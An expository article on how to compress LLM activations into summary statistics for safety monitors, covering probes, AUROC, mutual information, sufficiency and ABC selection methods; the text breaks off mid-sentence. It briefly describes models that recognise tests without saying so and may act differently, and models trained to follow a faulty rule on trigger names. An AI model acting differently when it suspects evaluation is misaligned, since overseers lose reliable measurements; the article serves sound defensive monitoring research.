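# Choosing summary statistics for monitoring model activations

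## Why a monitor of activations must compress them

Activation monitoring means checking a neural network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, for signs of something its operators want to catch, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or a deceptive answer. The network is usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots and coding agents. A monitor is any program that takes in these numbers and decides whether to raise an alarm. The operator chooses what follows an alarm, such as a refusal, a second check or a human review.

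An LLM processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token enters the model as a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Each layer combines a token's vector with information from earlier tokens and outputs a new vector for that token. These vectors are the activations, denoted X.

They add up quickly. Take vectors of 4,096 numbers (the length in Llama-3-8B, a fairly small open model), a model with 40 layers, and a conversation of 10,000 tokens, or roughly 7,500 English words:

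4,096 × 40 × 10,000 = 1,638,400,000

That is about 1.6 billion numbers for one conversation, or 3.3 GB at two bytes each. The text would fit in about 50 kilobytes. The model computes all of these numbers anyway, so reading them as it runs takes little extra computation, but a developer who wants to train a monitor usually has to store them. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this storage problem at Google DeepMind, where the team read only a single layer. Their longest prompts were about a million tokens, and the activations for a full set of such prompts did not fit in the memory of their accelerator chips. Moving the data in and out made training 22 times as expensive as training on short prompts.

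### Probes, thresholds and errors

The simplest monitor is a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from activations. To train one, a developer collects texts for which the answer to some yes/no question is known, runs them through the model, saves the activations, and fits the probe to predict the answer, which is the target property, Y. A linear probe computes a score by multiplying each number in a vector by a weight and adding up the results. The operator picks a threshold, and any score above it raises an alarm.

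Two rates describe how well that works. The true positive rate is the share of harmful cases that raise an alarm, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that do. If 50 out of 1,000 harmless requests set off the monitor, its false positive rate is 5%. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it, so neither means much without the other.

To compare probes without settling on a threshold, researchers mostly use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as a probability. Draw a random positive case with score S⁺ and a random negative case with score S⁻:

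AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Because AUROC averages over every pair of a harmful and a harmless case, a probe can score well and still miss most harmful cases at the threshold that keeps false alarms to a number its operator can handle.

### Why more numbers call for more examples

A monitor must compress activations mainly to avoid overfitting, and secondarily to save storage. A linear probe has one weight for every number it reads, and with enough weights it can fit any labels in its training data.

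Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, worked out how much. Take N vectors of d numbers each, with no d of them linearly dependent, and label every vector by tossing a coin. The probability that some linear rule (with its boundary through the origin) reproduces all the labels is

P(N, d) = 2^−(N−1) × [ C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1) ]

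where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. As long as N is no larger than d, the bracket adds up to 2^(N−1) and the probability is 1, so the rule fits any labels whatever. At N = 2d the probability is exactly one half. Cover therefore put the capacity of a linear unit at two random examples per weight.

A probe with 4,096 weights can therefore always fit 4,096 labels assigned by coin toss, and it can fit 8,192 of them half the time. A probe that reads one token's vectors from all 40 layers has 163,840 weights. It could separate 1,000 conversations under any labelling, so perfectly separating them is not by itself evidence that it has found the property.

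Cover assumed random labels and deliberately left out two things that help in practice: cases of the same class tend to cluster, and training methods tend to place the boundary sensibly between the clusters. Probes often need far fewer examples than his formula might suggest. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on conversations written by other LLMs. For two properties, high-stakes situations and replies that could injure someone, 80 conversations brought probes on Gemma-3-27B-IT within a few hundredths of their best AUROC. For a third, whether a reply followed the user's instruction, cutting the set from 590 conversations to 80 lowered AUROC by as much as 0.21. The drop was due to coverage, since examples of one kind of broken instruction did little to help the probe detect the other kinds.

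So Cover's result limits what we can conclude from a good fit to the training data, but it doesn't predict well how many labels a given probe will need. It still matters here because labelled examples are scarcest for the behaviours that developers most want to catch. When the sample is small, a probe with fewer inputs is less likely to fit it by chance.

### What a summary looks like

A summary statistic, or summary, is any function of the activations that yields fewer numbers. Its symbol is T. Some common ones:

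- A mean vector averages one layer's vectors over all tokens, leaving 4,096 numbers of the original 1.6 billion.
- A probe score is a single number, fitted to one property.
- A distance from normal activity is a single number for how far the activations lie from those the model produces on ordinary inputs.

Every monitor must compress activations, because an alarm is a single yes or no. The developer controls which numbers are discarded and where.

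Compressing activations sometimes loses very little accuracy. *GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites an activation vector as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Across 24 classification tasks on Gemma-2-9B, its probes used 3.8 features on average and reached 80.49% accuracy. Probes given all of the roughly 16,000 features were only 1.17 percentage points more accurate.

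Other summaries discard the information the monitor needs. *AP-OOD* (2026), a paper on detecting unfamiliar text, includes a toy case in which the normal and abnormal sequences have indistinguishable means. If one text has token values of +1 and −1 and another has 0 and 0, both average to zero, and a monitor that sees only the average cannot tell them apart, however many labelled examples it gets.

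### Two different jobs

A probe detects a property that the developer has specified and has examples of. Developers also use monitors to detect that something unusual is happening, without identifying what. For this, they need only examples of normal activity, and the natural summary is a distance from that activity.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a concrete recipe. Take the last token of the prompt and compute δ, the change in its vector from one layer to the next. Subtract μ, the average change on clean inputs, divide each entry by σ, its usual spread, and take the length of what remains:

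s = ‖(δ − μ) / σ‖

The division gives a small shift a lot of weight if it occurs in a number that hardly varies on clean inputs, which is where the method's developers found the most informative anomalies. The method then combines the scores from all layers into one. This is a simplified form of the Mahalanobis distance, which in full also accounts for correlations between the numbers. High dimension is a problem here too, because the full version needs an estimate of how every pair of numbers varies together, which means about 8.4 million quantities for vectors of 4,096 numbers.

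*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compares a linear probe trained with labelled unsafe examples to a Mahalanobis distance fitted only to safe ones. Both were tested on six models for detecting harmful requests, hateful language and adversarial attacks, using the activation at the last token of the model's own response.

| Model | AUROC, probe | AUROC, distance | True positives at 5% false positives, probe | True positives at 5% false positives, distance |
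|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.993 | 0.892 | 96% | 46% |
| LLaMA3 8B | 0.972 | 0.913 | 91% | 41% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.993 | 0.914 | 96% | 46% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.990 | 0.843 | 95% | 42% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.983 | 0.901 | 94% | 64% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.982 | 0.756 | 88% | 26% |

Labels help a great deal when the harm that occurs is the kind they describe. The table also shows that a detector with a good AUROC can still miss many unsafe cases. On LLaMA3, the distance has an AUROC of 0.913 but misses well over half of the unsafe cases at a 5% false positive rate. Chen and colleagues designed better detectors that narrow the gap but don't close it.

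Unusual inputs are also not necessarily harmful. When the same researchers added two kinds of harmless text that one of their detectors had not been trained on, its AUROC ranged from 0.265 to 0.750, depending on the model. An AUROC below 0.5 means that the detector tended to rate harmless cases as more unusual than harmful ones. A small labelled sample restored most of the lost performance, but the approach was appealing because it didn't need labels.

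The second job matters because nobody can label a problem they have not thought of. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) tried to imitate that situation by training models to answer correctly when one set of names appeared in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when another set did. The strictest detectors learned only from the correct behavior. Some detected the faulty behavior very well on some tasks, especially arithmetic, but none worked across all tasks and models.

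### Measuring information in bits

To say how much a summary keeps, one needs a unit. Information theory supplies it, starting from entropy, the average uncertainty about a variable before anyone looks at the evidence:

H(Y) = − Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For a yes/no label that is equally often yes and no, H(Y) is 1 bit. Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains on average once T is known:

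H(Y | T) = Σ p(t) H(Y | T = t)

Mutual information is the difference between them, the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from learning T:

I(Y; T) = H(Y) − H(Y | T)

Suppose the label is positive in half of cases and T is a flag with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 10%. When the flag is up, the label has a 0.9 chance of being positive, so the remaining uncertainty about it is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits. When the flag is down, the chance is 0.1 and the uncertainty is the same. The flag therefore gives about 0.53 bits of information about the label, out of a possible 1.

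A flag that is right nine times in ten carries only 0.53 bits out of a possible 1, because one error in ten leaves a lot of doubt about any single case. The measure also doesn't depend on whether the flag is raised mostly for positives or mostly for negatives. A flag raised for 10% of the positives and 90% of the negatives carries the same 0.53 bits, because anyone who knows those rates can reverse its meaning.

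The same formula gives I(Y; X) for the raw activations. Statisticians call a summary sufficient when I(Y; T) equals I(Y; X), because it has lost no information about the property.

### Why read activations at all

Mutual information also makes trouble for the whole enterprise. Gao points out that activations are a fixed function of the model's input. If O is everything an observer can see, and it includes the complete input, then

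I(Y; X | O) = 0

meaning that the activations add no information about Y for someone who already has O. Such an observer could in principle rerun the model. Activations can add information in the strict sense only if O leaves something out, such as hidden instructions.

The main advantage of activations is easier access. A probe reuses numbers the model has already computed, whereas a second LLM that reads every conversation can nearly double the computing bill. On prompts seeking help with cyberattacks, Kramár and colleagues' probes were about as accurate as LLM classifiers at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and Google now runs probes in Gemini. Text monitors still have a slight edge in accuracy. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared the two on responses from one 32-billion-parameter model and found AUROCs of 0.995 and 0.996 for text monitors and 0.965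 to 0.982 for probes. But in tests at Anthropic, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) found that a probe and a text classifier make more independent errors than two text classifiers do, so each can catch some of what the other misses.

The other reason to monitor activations is that they may reveal things the model's output does not mention. This hope is reasonable, but the evidence so far is mixed. A common example is evaluation awareness, where a model represents its situation as a test and may behave differently as a result. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a model to translate activations into English and applied it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Signs of evaluation awareness appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model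 never mentioned a test. However, they had no ground truth to check these results against. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) created a ground truth by training a model to print a marker when it classed a prompt as a test, but otherwise not to mention this. None of the methods in that study, including probes, reliably predicted the marker from the activations.

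Any monitor built on these signals has to work from a summary, and a developer with several candidates needs a way to rank them. The obvious rule is to prefer the summary T with the highest I(Y; T), the one that keeps the most information about Y, the property the monitor is meant to detect. Is the highest-ranked summary good enough to monitor with?

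## When a summary loses nothing about a property

A sufficient summary loses no information about Y, so no other summary can rank higher. Statisticians have studied such summaries for a century, mostly to estimate an unknown constant from repeated measurements. Their results carry over to monitors with small changes. The most useful result is that a single number can keep all the information about a yes/no property, however many activations there are.

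### Fisher's idea

Fisher (1922) wanted criteria for judging a statistic, meaning any quantity computed from data. He called a statistic sufficient if it captured all the relevant information in the sample.

Suppose a coin lands heads with unknown probability θ. Someone tosses it ten times and gets a particular sequence x with k heads. If the tosses are independent, the probability of exactly that sequence is

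P(x | θ) = θ^k (1 − θ)^(10−k)

The order of the heads and tails does not affect this probability. If k is 7, there are 120 possible sequences, and each has probability 1/120 given k, whatever θ is. Learning which sequence occurred therefore adds no information about θ beyond what k provides, so k is sufficient.

The factorisation criterion turns this into a general test. T is sufficient for θ exactly when we can write

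P(x | θ) = g(T(x), θ) × h(x)

Here g depends on the data only through T, and h does not depend on θ. When we compare two values of θ on the same data, h cancels, so the comparison depends on the data only through T. In the coin example, T is k, g is the whole expression above, and h is 1.

The number of heads, k, is sufficient for θ only under a model in which the coin's bias θ stays the same for every toss. If the bias could change halfway through, five heads followed by five tails would suggest a change, while alternating heads and tails would not, even though k is 5 in both cases.

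### From an unknown constant to a label

A monitor's target is not a constant. Y is a label that varies from one conversation to the next, so it has a probability distribution of its own. Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2017), in *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, use the matching definition, under which T is sufficient when

P(Y | X) = P(Y | T(X))

Someone who has only the summary would then give the same probability of harm as someone who has every activation. An equivalent condition is closer to the coin example:

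P(X | T, Y) = P(X | T)

Among conversations with the same summary, the harmful and harmless ones have the same distribution of activations, so nothing the summary left out can help separate them. Both equations mean that X and Y are independent given T.

The second equation does not include either class's share of the traffic, so a summary that is sufficient at one base rate is sufficient at another, provided that the activations within each class keep the same distribution. This is useful because developers often train probes on sets where half the examples are harmful, while in real use only one request in many thousands may be harmful. The number of bits does change with the base rate.

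### Processing cannot add information

The data processing inequality is the rule that no function of the activations can hold more information about Y than the activations themselves:

I(Y; T) ≤ I(Y; X)

Its proof needs only the chain rule, which splits the information in a pair of variables into what one of them gives and what the other then adds. We can split the pair (X, T) in either order:

I(Y; X, T) = I(Y; X) + I(Y; T | X)

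I(Y; X, T) = I(Y; T) + I(Y; X | T)

The term I(Y; T | X) is what T adds for someone who already has X. It is zero, because that person can compute T. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(Y; X) − I(Y; T) = I(Y; X | T)

Conditional mutual information is never negative, so the inequality follows. The right-hand side is the information lost, and it is zero exactly when Y and X are independent given T. So the data processing inequality is an equality exactly when T is sufficient.

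Shwartz-Ziv (2021), in *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, gives the loss in a form that is easier to picture. It is the average, over all activations x, of

Σ P(y | x) log₂ [ P(y | x) / P(y | T(x)) ]

with the sum running over the values of Y. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the probabilities based on the summary are from those based on the activations.

Suppose two patterns of activations are equally common, and the chance of harm is 0.9 for one and 0.5 for the other. A summary that merges them leaves the monitor with a chance of 0.7 for both, which loses an average of about 0.15 bits of information about harm in each of these cases. A larger classifier on top of the summary could not recover that information, because the data processing inequality applies to every further step of processing. If both patterns had a 0.7 chance of harm, merging them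 would lose no information about harm.

A developer can estimate from data how much a summary loses about a property, but cannot certify that the loss is zero without some restriction on the distribution. Györfi, Linder and Walk (2023), in *Lossless Transformations and Excess Risk Bounds in Statistical Inference*, left open whether any test could settle this without such restrictions. Sutherland (2026), in *Conditional Independence Is Not (Quite) Pointwise Testable*, showed that none can. If a test wrongly reports a loss at most 5% of the time given enough data, then for some continuous distributions where there is a loss, it detects that loss barely more than 5% of the time, however much data it gets. The problem goes away if T takes discrete values, such as a score rounded to two decimals, because one can then test whether X and Y are independent at each value. It also goes away under explicit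 limits on how quickly the distribution of X and Y changes with T.

### What a sufficient summary guarantees

A monitor exists to support decisions, and sufficiency has a direct meaning there. Let L(Y, a) be the loss from taking action a when the label is Y. For someone who has seen the activations x, the best action is the one that minimises

Σ P(y | x) L(y, a)

If T is sufficient, P(y | x) equals P(y | T(x)), so anyone who has only T minimises the same expected loss and picks the same action. The best decision from the summary is therefore as good as the best decision from all the activations, for any loss that depends only on Y and the action.

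When the only choices are to raise an alarm or not, the best rule is to raise one when the probability of harm exceeds F / (F + M), where F is the loss from a false alarm and M is the loss from a missed case. Operators with different priorities can use the same sufficient summary and change only this threshold: about 1% for one who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm, and about 99% for one who considers a false alarm 100 times as bad as a miss.

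A summary that is not sufficient may still be perfect for one of these operators. In the earlier example, the merged patterns had chances of 0.9 and 0.5. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best policy is to raise an alarm on both patterns, so merging them does no harm. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.8, and the best policy is to raise an alarm only on the 0.9 pattern. The merged summary makes that impossible. Counting each miss as a loss of 1, merging raises the average loss on these cases from 0.45 to 0.70.

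For finite sets of observations, *Statistical reduction before the target is known* (de Heide, 2026) gives a short proof of the classical result that a summary preserves the lowest achievable loss in every decision problem if and only if it is sufficient. An operator who will only ever use one fixed threshold doesn't need a sufficient summary, because the yes-or-no alarm is enough for that decision. Sufficiency is useful because thresholds and the losses assigned to errors change after the monitor is built, and an insufficient summary may have discarded information that the new decision needs.

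Mutual information corresponds to one particular loss, in which the action is a forecast Q of the label Y and the penalty is −log₂ Q(Y). *On Experiments* (van Rooyen, 2025) shows that the lowest average penalty when forecasting from T is H(Y | T), so the information lost is the extra penalty for forecasting from T instead of X. Ranking insufficient summaries by I(Y; T) therefore ranks them by how well they support probability forecasts. Van Rooyen also warns that a different loss can change the order.

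A small loss of information does limit the damage. *Bounds on the Excess Minimum Risk via Generalized Information Divergence Measures* (2025) develops a family of such limits, and the simplest of this type covers losses between 0 and some maximum M:

extra average loss ≤ M × √(½ ln 2 × bits lost)

Losing 0.01 bits can thus add at most about 6% of M. This bound is useful for a common property but nearly useless for a rare one. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, the label has only 0.0114 bits of entropy. A summary that discards everything loses no more than that, yet a monitor using it misses every harmful request or flags every harmless one. The exact guarantee does not have this problem, because a sufficient summary is as good as the activations at any base rate.

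A summary that is sufficient for Y is guaranteed to keep all the information a decision needs only if the loss depends on nothing except Y and the action. Suppose Y is whether a request seeks help with a cyberattack, but the operator cares much more about attacks on hospitals. A summary can be sufficient for Y and contain no information about the target. The remedy is to redefine Y to include that distinction.

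### The smallest sufficient summary

A summary can be sufficient without being any smaller than the data. Setting T = X, for example, loses nothing but leaves the monitor with the same 1.6 billion numbers. Hafez-Kolahi and Kasaei (2019) point out in *Information Bottleneck and its Applications in Deep Learning* that copying the whole signal can hardly count as extracting the relevant part.

The extra condition is that the summary be minimal, meaning that we can compute it from every other sufficient summary. In the coin example, recording the number of heads in the first five tosses and the number in the last five is sufficient but not minimal. We can add the two numbers to get k, but we cannot recover them from k, and the split adds no information about θ. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (Cvitkovic and Koliander, 2019) describes a minimal sufficient summary as one that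 loses some information about Y under any irreversible processing.

For a monitor, this means grouping two activation patterns together exactly when they imply the same probabilities for Y. A finer grouping keeps irrelevant detail, which gives a probe more chances to overfit, and a coarser one merges cases that might need different decisions.

Some authors define the minimal summary as the sufficient one with the lowest I(X; T), meaning it retains the fewest bits about the activations. This works for discrete data, but Cvitkovic and Koliander note that I(X; T) is infinite whenever X is continuous and T is a non-constant continuous function of X. For activations treated as real numbers, this definition therefore cannot distinguish a good summary from one that keeps unnecessary information, though the definition by grouping still works.

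### One number for a yes/no property

Write r(x) for the probability that the property holds, given the activations:

r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x)

This is the posterior probability, and it is both sufficient and minimal.

The summary r(X) is sufficient because every activation pattern with r(x) = 0.3 has a 30% chance of being harmful. Averaged over all such patterns, the chance is still 30%, and learning which pattern occurred doesn't change it. The same holds for any other value of r(x), so P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | r(X)).

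The summary r(X) = P(Y = 1 | X) is minimal because we can compute it from any sufficient summary T. Every such T satisfies P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y = 1 | T), and the right-hand side is a function of T.

Tegmark and Wu (2019) prove in *Pareto-optimal data compression for binary classification tasks* that, for a label with n possible values, the probabilities of those values given the data keep all the information the data has about the label. The probabilities add up to 1, so a summary needs at most n − 1 numbers. Ten yes/no properties have 1,024 possible combinations, so a summary may need 1,023 numbers if decisions depend on the combination. If each decision depends on only one property, ten numbers are enough.

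Any reversible rescaling of r is equally good. The most useful is the log-odds, which Bayes' rule splits into two parts:

log [ r(x) / (1 − r(x)) ] = log [ p(x | Y = 1) / p(x | Y = 0) ] + log [ P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0) ]

The log-odds that a case is harmful equal the log-likelihood ratio, which compares how probable the activations are in harmful and in harmless cases, plus a constant set by the base rate. Only the ratio depends on the activations, so a score proportional to it remains sufficient when harm becomes rarer, and the operator just has to move the threshold.

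One number is a compact summary even though a real number can in principle have endless decimals, because the exact decimals hardly matter. Tegmark and Wu show that, under mild smoothness conditions, sorting r into enough narrow bins keeps as much of the information as one likes.

In practice, nobody knows r. A trained probe's score estimates r or its log-odds, and little information is lost only if the estimate is good. The result also applies to only one property, so a score that is perfect for cyberattacks may contain no information about deception. De Heide proves an extreme case for summaries meant to serve every later question. If no two observations have proportional likelihoods across the possible answers, the only sufficient summaries are relabellings of the full data.

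### Two Gaussian examples

To see what the log-likelihood ratio looks like, suppose that activations follow a multivariate Gaussian distribution, the bell curve in many dimensions, within each class. It has a mean vector μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is quadratic in x, so the log-likelihood ratio is at most quadratic:

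½ (x − μ₀)ᵀ Σ₀⁻¹ (x − μ₀) − ½ (x − μ₁)ᵀ Σ₁⁻¹ (x − μ₁) + constant

The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the harmless and harmful classes. If both have the same covariance Σ, the quadratic terms cancel and leave

(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ x + constant

Suppose activations x with and without a property are Gaussian, with means μ₁ and μ₀ and the same covariance Σ. Then a linear probe with weights w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀) gives a single score, wᵀx, that keeps all the information x contains about the property. This is true whether x has two entries or 4,096.

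The inverse covariance matters a great deal because it can make a number well worth keeping even when its mean is the same in both classes. Suppose two numbers each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 within each class, and harm raises the mean of the first by 1 but doesn't change the mean of the second. A probe that uses only the difference of the means ignores the second number and has an AUROC of 0.76. The sufficient score subtracts 0.9 times the second number from the first, which cancels most of the noise they share and raises the AUROC to 0.95.

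Now let the classes differ in spread. Give both a mean of zero in 100 dimensions, with covariance I (every entry has variance 1 and none are correlated) for harmless cases and 2I for harmful ones. The linear terms vanish, and the log-likelihood ratio is

¼ ‖x‖² − 50 ln 2

so the squared length ‖x‖² is sufficient. It averages 100 in harmless cases and 200 in harmful ones. With equally common classes and equal costs, the best threshold is about 138.6, which gives a true positive rate of 99.2% and a false positive rate of 0.6%. Each squared entry is weak evidence on its own, but there are 100 of them to add up.

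No linear score separates the classes nearly as well as the squared length. By symmetry all directions are equivalent, and along any of them both classes are normally distributed around zero, with variances of 1 and 2, so the AUROC is exactly 0.5. A monitor can do a little better by raising an alarm when the score is far from zero in either direction, but the best such rule has a true positive rate of 41% and a false positive rate of 24%. When the classes are equally common, the squared length carries about 0.97 bits of information about the label and any single linear score carries about 0.04, so the linear score loses roughly 96% of the information.

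The squared length, by contrast, loses information about a shift in the mean. Suppose harmful and harmless activations both have covariance I, and their means differ by 3 units in some direction. A linear score along that direction is sufficient, but the squared distance from the harmless mean mixes the shift with the random variation of all 100 entries.

| Difference between the classes, in 100 dimensions | AUROC, best linear score | AUROC, squared distance from the harmless mean |
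|---|---|---|
| Mean moves by 3 units, same covariance | 0.98 | about 0.67 |
| Variance doubles, same mean | 0.50 | 0.9997 |

This may partly explain why the Mahalanobis distance did so much worse than the labelled probe in the tests by Chen and colleagues. A distance from normal activity gives no special weight to the direction in which harm moves the activations, because the detector is not given that direction.

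Real activations may not be Gaussian, so a developer cannot assume either formula applies. But the examples show that a poor result from a linear probe is weak evidence that the activations lack the information.

### A classical limit and why it doesn't apply

The Pitman–Koopman–Darmois theorem seems to contradict this. According to *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), Darmois published a version in 1935, about a year before Pitman and Koopman. Suppose we take n independent draws from a distribution with an unknown parameter θ, and the range of possible values does not depend on θ. Then, under some regularity conditions, a sufficient statistic can stay the same length as n grows only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family.

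Exponential families include coin tosses, Gaussians and the Poisson distribution for counts. In all of them, comparing values of θ requires only a fixed set of totals from the data, such as the number of heads. New draws change the totals but not how many are needed. For most other distributions, the number of summary values has to grow with the sample. The condition about the range is necessary because, for draws spread evenly between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest draw is sufficient by itself even though this is not an exponential family.

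*Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2015) takes the theorem as a strong sign that models outside the exponential family have no low-dimensional sufficient statistics. LLM activations almost certainly fall outside that family, but the theorem doesn't apply to a monitor's yes/no label, because it is about parameters that can take a continuous range of values.

Suppose we draw n values from a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. If its centre could be anywhere, the minimal sufficient statistic is the sorted list of all n values. But if the centre is known to be either 0 or 1, the sum of the draws' log-likelihood ratios between those two options is sufficient, and that sum is a single number however large n is.

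The limit could apply again if an operator wanted to estimate severity on a continuous scale. Sorting severity into ten grades would avoid this, because a summary needs at most nine numbers to keep all the information about which grade applies.

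## Methods for choosing or learning a summary

For a yes/no property, the ideal summary is r(X), the probability of the property given the activations. Nobody can write this function down, so a developer has to pick a summary from a list of candidates or learn one from labelled examples. Many methods for doing this come from approximate Bayesian computation (ABC), which scientists use to fit models that are easy to simulate but whose likelihoods they cannot calculate.

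### Why ABC needs summaries

In ABC the unknown is a parameter θ, such as a mutation rate. The scientist starts from a prior, which is a distribution over θ before seeing the data, and wants the posterior, which is the distribution after seeing them. Hoffmann and Onnela (2026), in *Unifying Summary Statistic Selection for Approximate Bayesian Computation*, describe three steps:

1. Draw a value of θ from the prior, simulate a dataset with it, and repeat this many times.
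2. Measure the distance between each simulated dataset and the observed one.
3. Keep the values of θ whose datasets are closer than some threshold ε.

The accepted values approximate the posterior, and a smaller ε gives a better approximation, but few simulations come close to a large dataset. If ten coin tosses give seven heads, and every bias between 0 and 1 was equally likely beforehand, a simulation reproduces the exact sequence once in 1,320 attempts on average and the number of heads once in 11. Both ways of matching give the same posterior, because the number of heads is sufficient. For 100 tosses with 70 heads, the rates are about 1 in 3 × 10²⁷ for the sequence and 1 in 101 for the number of heads.

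ABC fails on large datasets unless the scientist compares summaries of the data, preferably only a few. *Early mutation bursts in colorectal tumors* fits a model of tumour growth this way and keeps the set of summaries small because uninformative ones add noise to the distance. Adding an informative summary can also hurt. *Likelihood-free Markov chain Monte Carlo* (2010) compares summarising draws from an exponential distribution by their mean, their standard deviation, or both. The mean is already sufficient for that distribution's one parameter, so adding the standard deviation can only make matches rarer.

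As ε approaches zero, the distribution of the accepted values converges to the posterior given the summary. This may differ from the posterior given the data, because the summary can lose information that more simulation cannot recover.

For a monitor, the label Y takes the place of θ, and labelled conversations take the place of simulations. But a developer may have only a few hundred examples of real harm, far fewer than the million datasets a scientist can often simulate. Methods that fit the summary to a single observed dataset, which is usually all a scientist has to explain, also transfer badly because a monitor has to work on every conversation that arrives.

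### Picking from a list of candidates

Joyce and Marjoram (2008) started from a list of candidate summaries and added them one at a time until the posterior stopped changing. As Hoffmann and Onnela describe it, the method scores each candidate by

Δ = max over θ of | log P(θ | old summaries and candidate) − log P(θ | old summaries) |

If Δ differs significantly from zero, the candidate stays. When no remaining candidate passes, the set counts as approximately sufficient.

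Taking the maximum is a mistake, because values of θ that the data have practically ruled out then count as much as plausible ones. If two bell-shaped posteriors have the same centre but slightly different widths, Δ is infinite, because their ratio grows without limit in the tails. The stopping point also depends on the computing budget. With unlimited simulations, the test would reject only useless or redundant candidates.

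Adding candidates one by one can also miss useful pairs. Suppose two flags are each raised independently at random half the time, and a conversation is harmful exactly when they differ. Neither flag alone carries any information about harm, so the procedure would reject both, even though together they determine whether the conversation is harmful.

Nunes and Balding (2010) instead compared subsets of the candidate statistics and kept the one whose posterior had the lowest entropy on the observed data. This seems sensible because low entropy means a precise estimate.

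Hoffmann and Onnela give a small example where choosing a summary by minimising posterior entropy fails. They draw four values from a normal distribution with mean zero and unknown precision θ (one divided by the variance). The average of the squared values is sufficient for θ. Their prior has a mean of 1.5 and an entropy of 1.36 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If the average square is 0.3, the estimate of θ rises to about 2.2 and the entropy to 1.47 nats. Minimising entropy would therefore discard the sufficient statistic and leave only the prior.

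This happens for 30% of the datasets the model generates, and more often for surprising ones, where the estimate should change the most. The same statistic lowers the average entropy over all datasets to 0.87, so a rule based on that average would keep it. *Summary Statistics in Approximate Bayesian Computation* also notes that the entropy on one dataset may not represent the expected entropy.

A monitor built on this rule would fail in the cases that matter most. If 1% of requests are harmful, the label has 0.08 bits of entropy. Evidence that raises the chance of harm to 50% for one request also raises the entropy to 1 bit, so a rule that favors certainty would discard that evidence.

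### Predicting the parameter

Fearnhead and Prangle (2012) used the posterior mean, E(θ | x), as the summary. Zammit-Mangion, Sainsbury-Dale and Huser (2024) explain in *Neural Methods for Amortized Inference* that this estimate has the smallest average squared error. One can therefore learn it by training a neural network on simulated pairs of parameters and datasets to predict the parameter from the dataset. The resulting summary has one number per parameter.

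Li and Tang (2026), in *Neural Estimation of Summary Statistics for Simulation-Based Inference with Non-asymptotic Guarantees*, point out that an informative summary sometimes needs more numbers than there are parameters. Hoffmann and Onnela give an extreme case by changing their example so that the precision is |θ| and the prior is symmetric around zero. θ and −θ then fit any dataset equally well, so the posterior has two mirror-image peaks, and its mean, which is used as the summary, is zero for every dataset.

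This weakness disappears for a yes/no label. Code harmful as 1 and harmless as 0, and the posterior mean is

E(Y | X) = 1 × P(Y = 1 | X) + 0 × P(Y = 0 | X) = r(X)

which is sufficient and minimal. Training a probe with squared error therefore aims at the same ideal summary as training it with cross-entropy.

If a label has more than two values, its mean doesn't determine the probability of each value. For example, if severity has grades 1, 2 and 3, a case that is certainly grade 2 has the same mean as one that is equally likely to be grade 1 or grade 3. Giving each grade its own 0/1 label solves this, because the mean of each label is then the probability of that grade.

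Another family of methods maximises Fisher information, which measures how quickly the distribution of a summary changes as the parameter moves:

F(θ) = average of [ ∂/∂θ log P(T | θ) ]²

For ten tosses of a fair coin, the number of heads has a Fisher information of 40 about the probability of heads, and the number of heads in the first five tosses has 20. With several parameters, the Fisher information is a matrix, and these methods maximise its determinant.

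In large samples the posterior is approximately normal with covariance F⁻¹, so its entropy is −½ log det F plus a constant, and maximising Fisher information minimises posterior entropy. Hoffmann and Onnela object that in small samples Fisher information ignores the prior. The scientist also has to choose a value of θ at which to evaluate it, and a summary that is excellent at that value may be useless at others. The method requires differentiating with respect to θ, which is impossible when θ is a yes/no label, so a monitor can use it directly only if its target is a continuous quantity such as severity.

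### Training a network to maximise information

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Approximate Sufficient Statistics for Implicit Models*, a different team from the Chen and colleagues who compared detectors of unsafe text, maximise mutual information directly. They train two networks together. The first turns a dataset into a short summary. The second, called a critic, takes a parameter value and a summary and outputs a score c for how well they match. In a matched pair, both come from the same simulation. In a mismatched pair, the parameter comes from a different one. Both networks are adjusted by training to maximise

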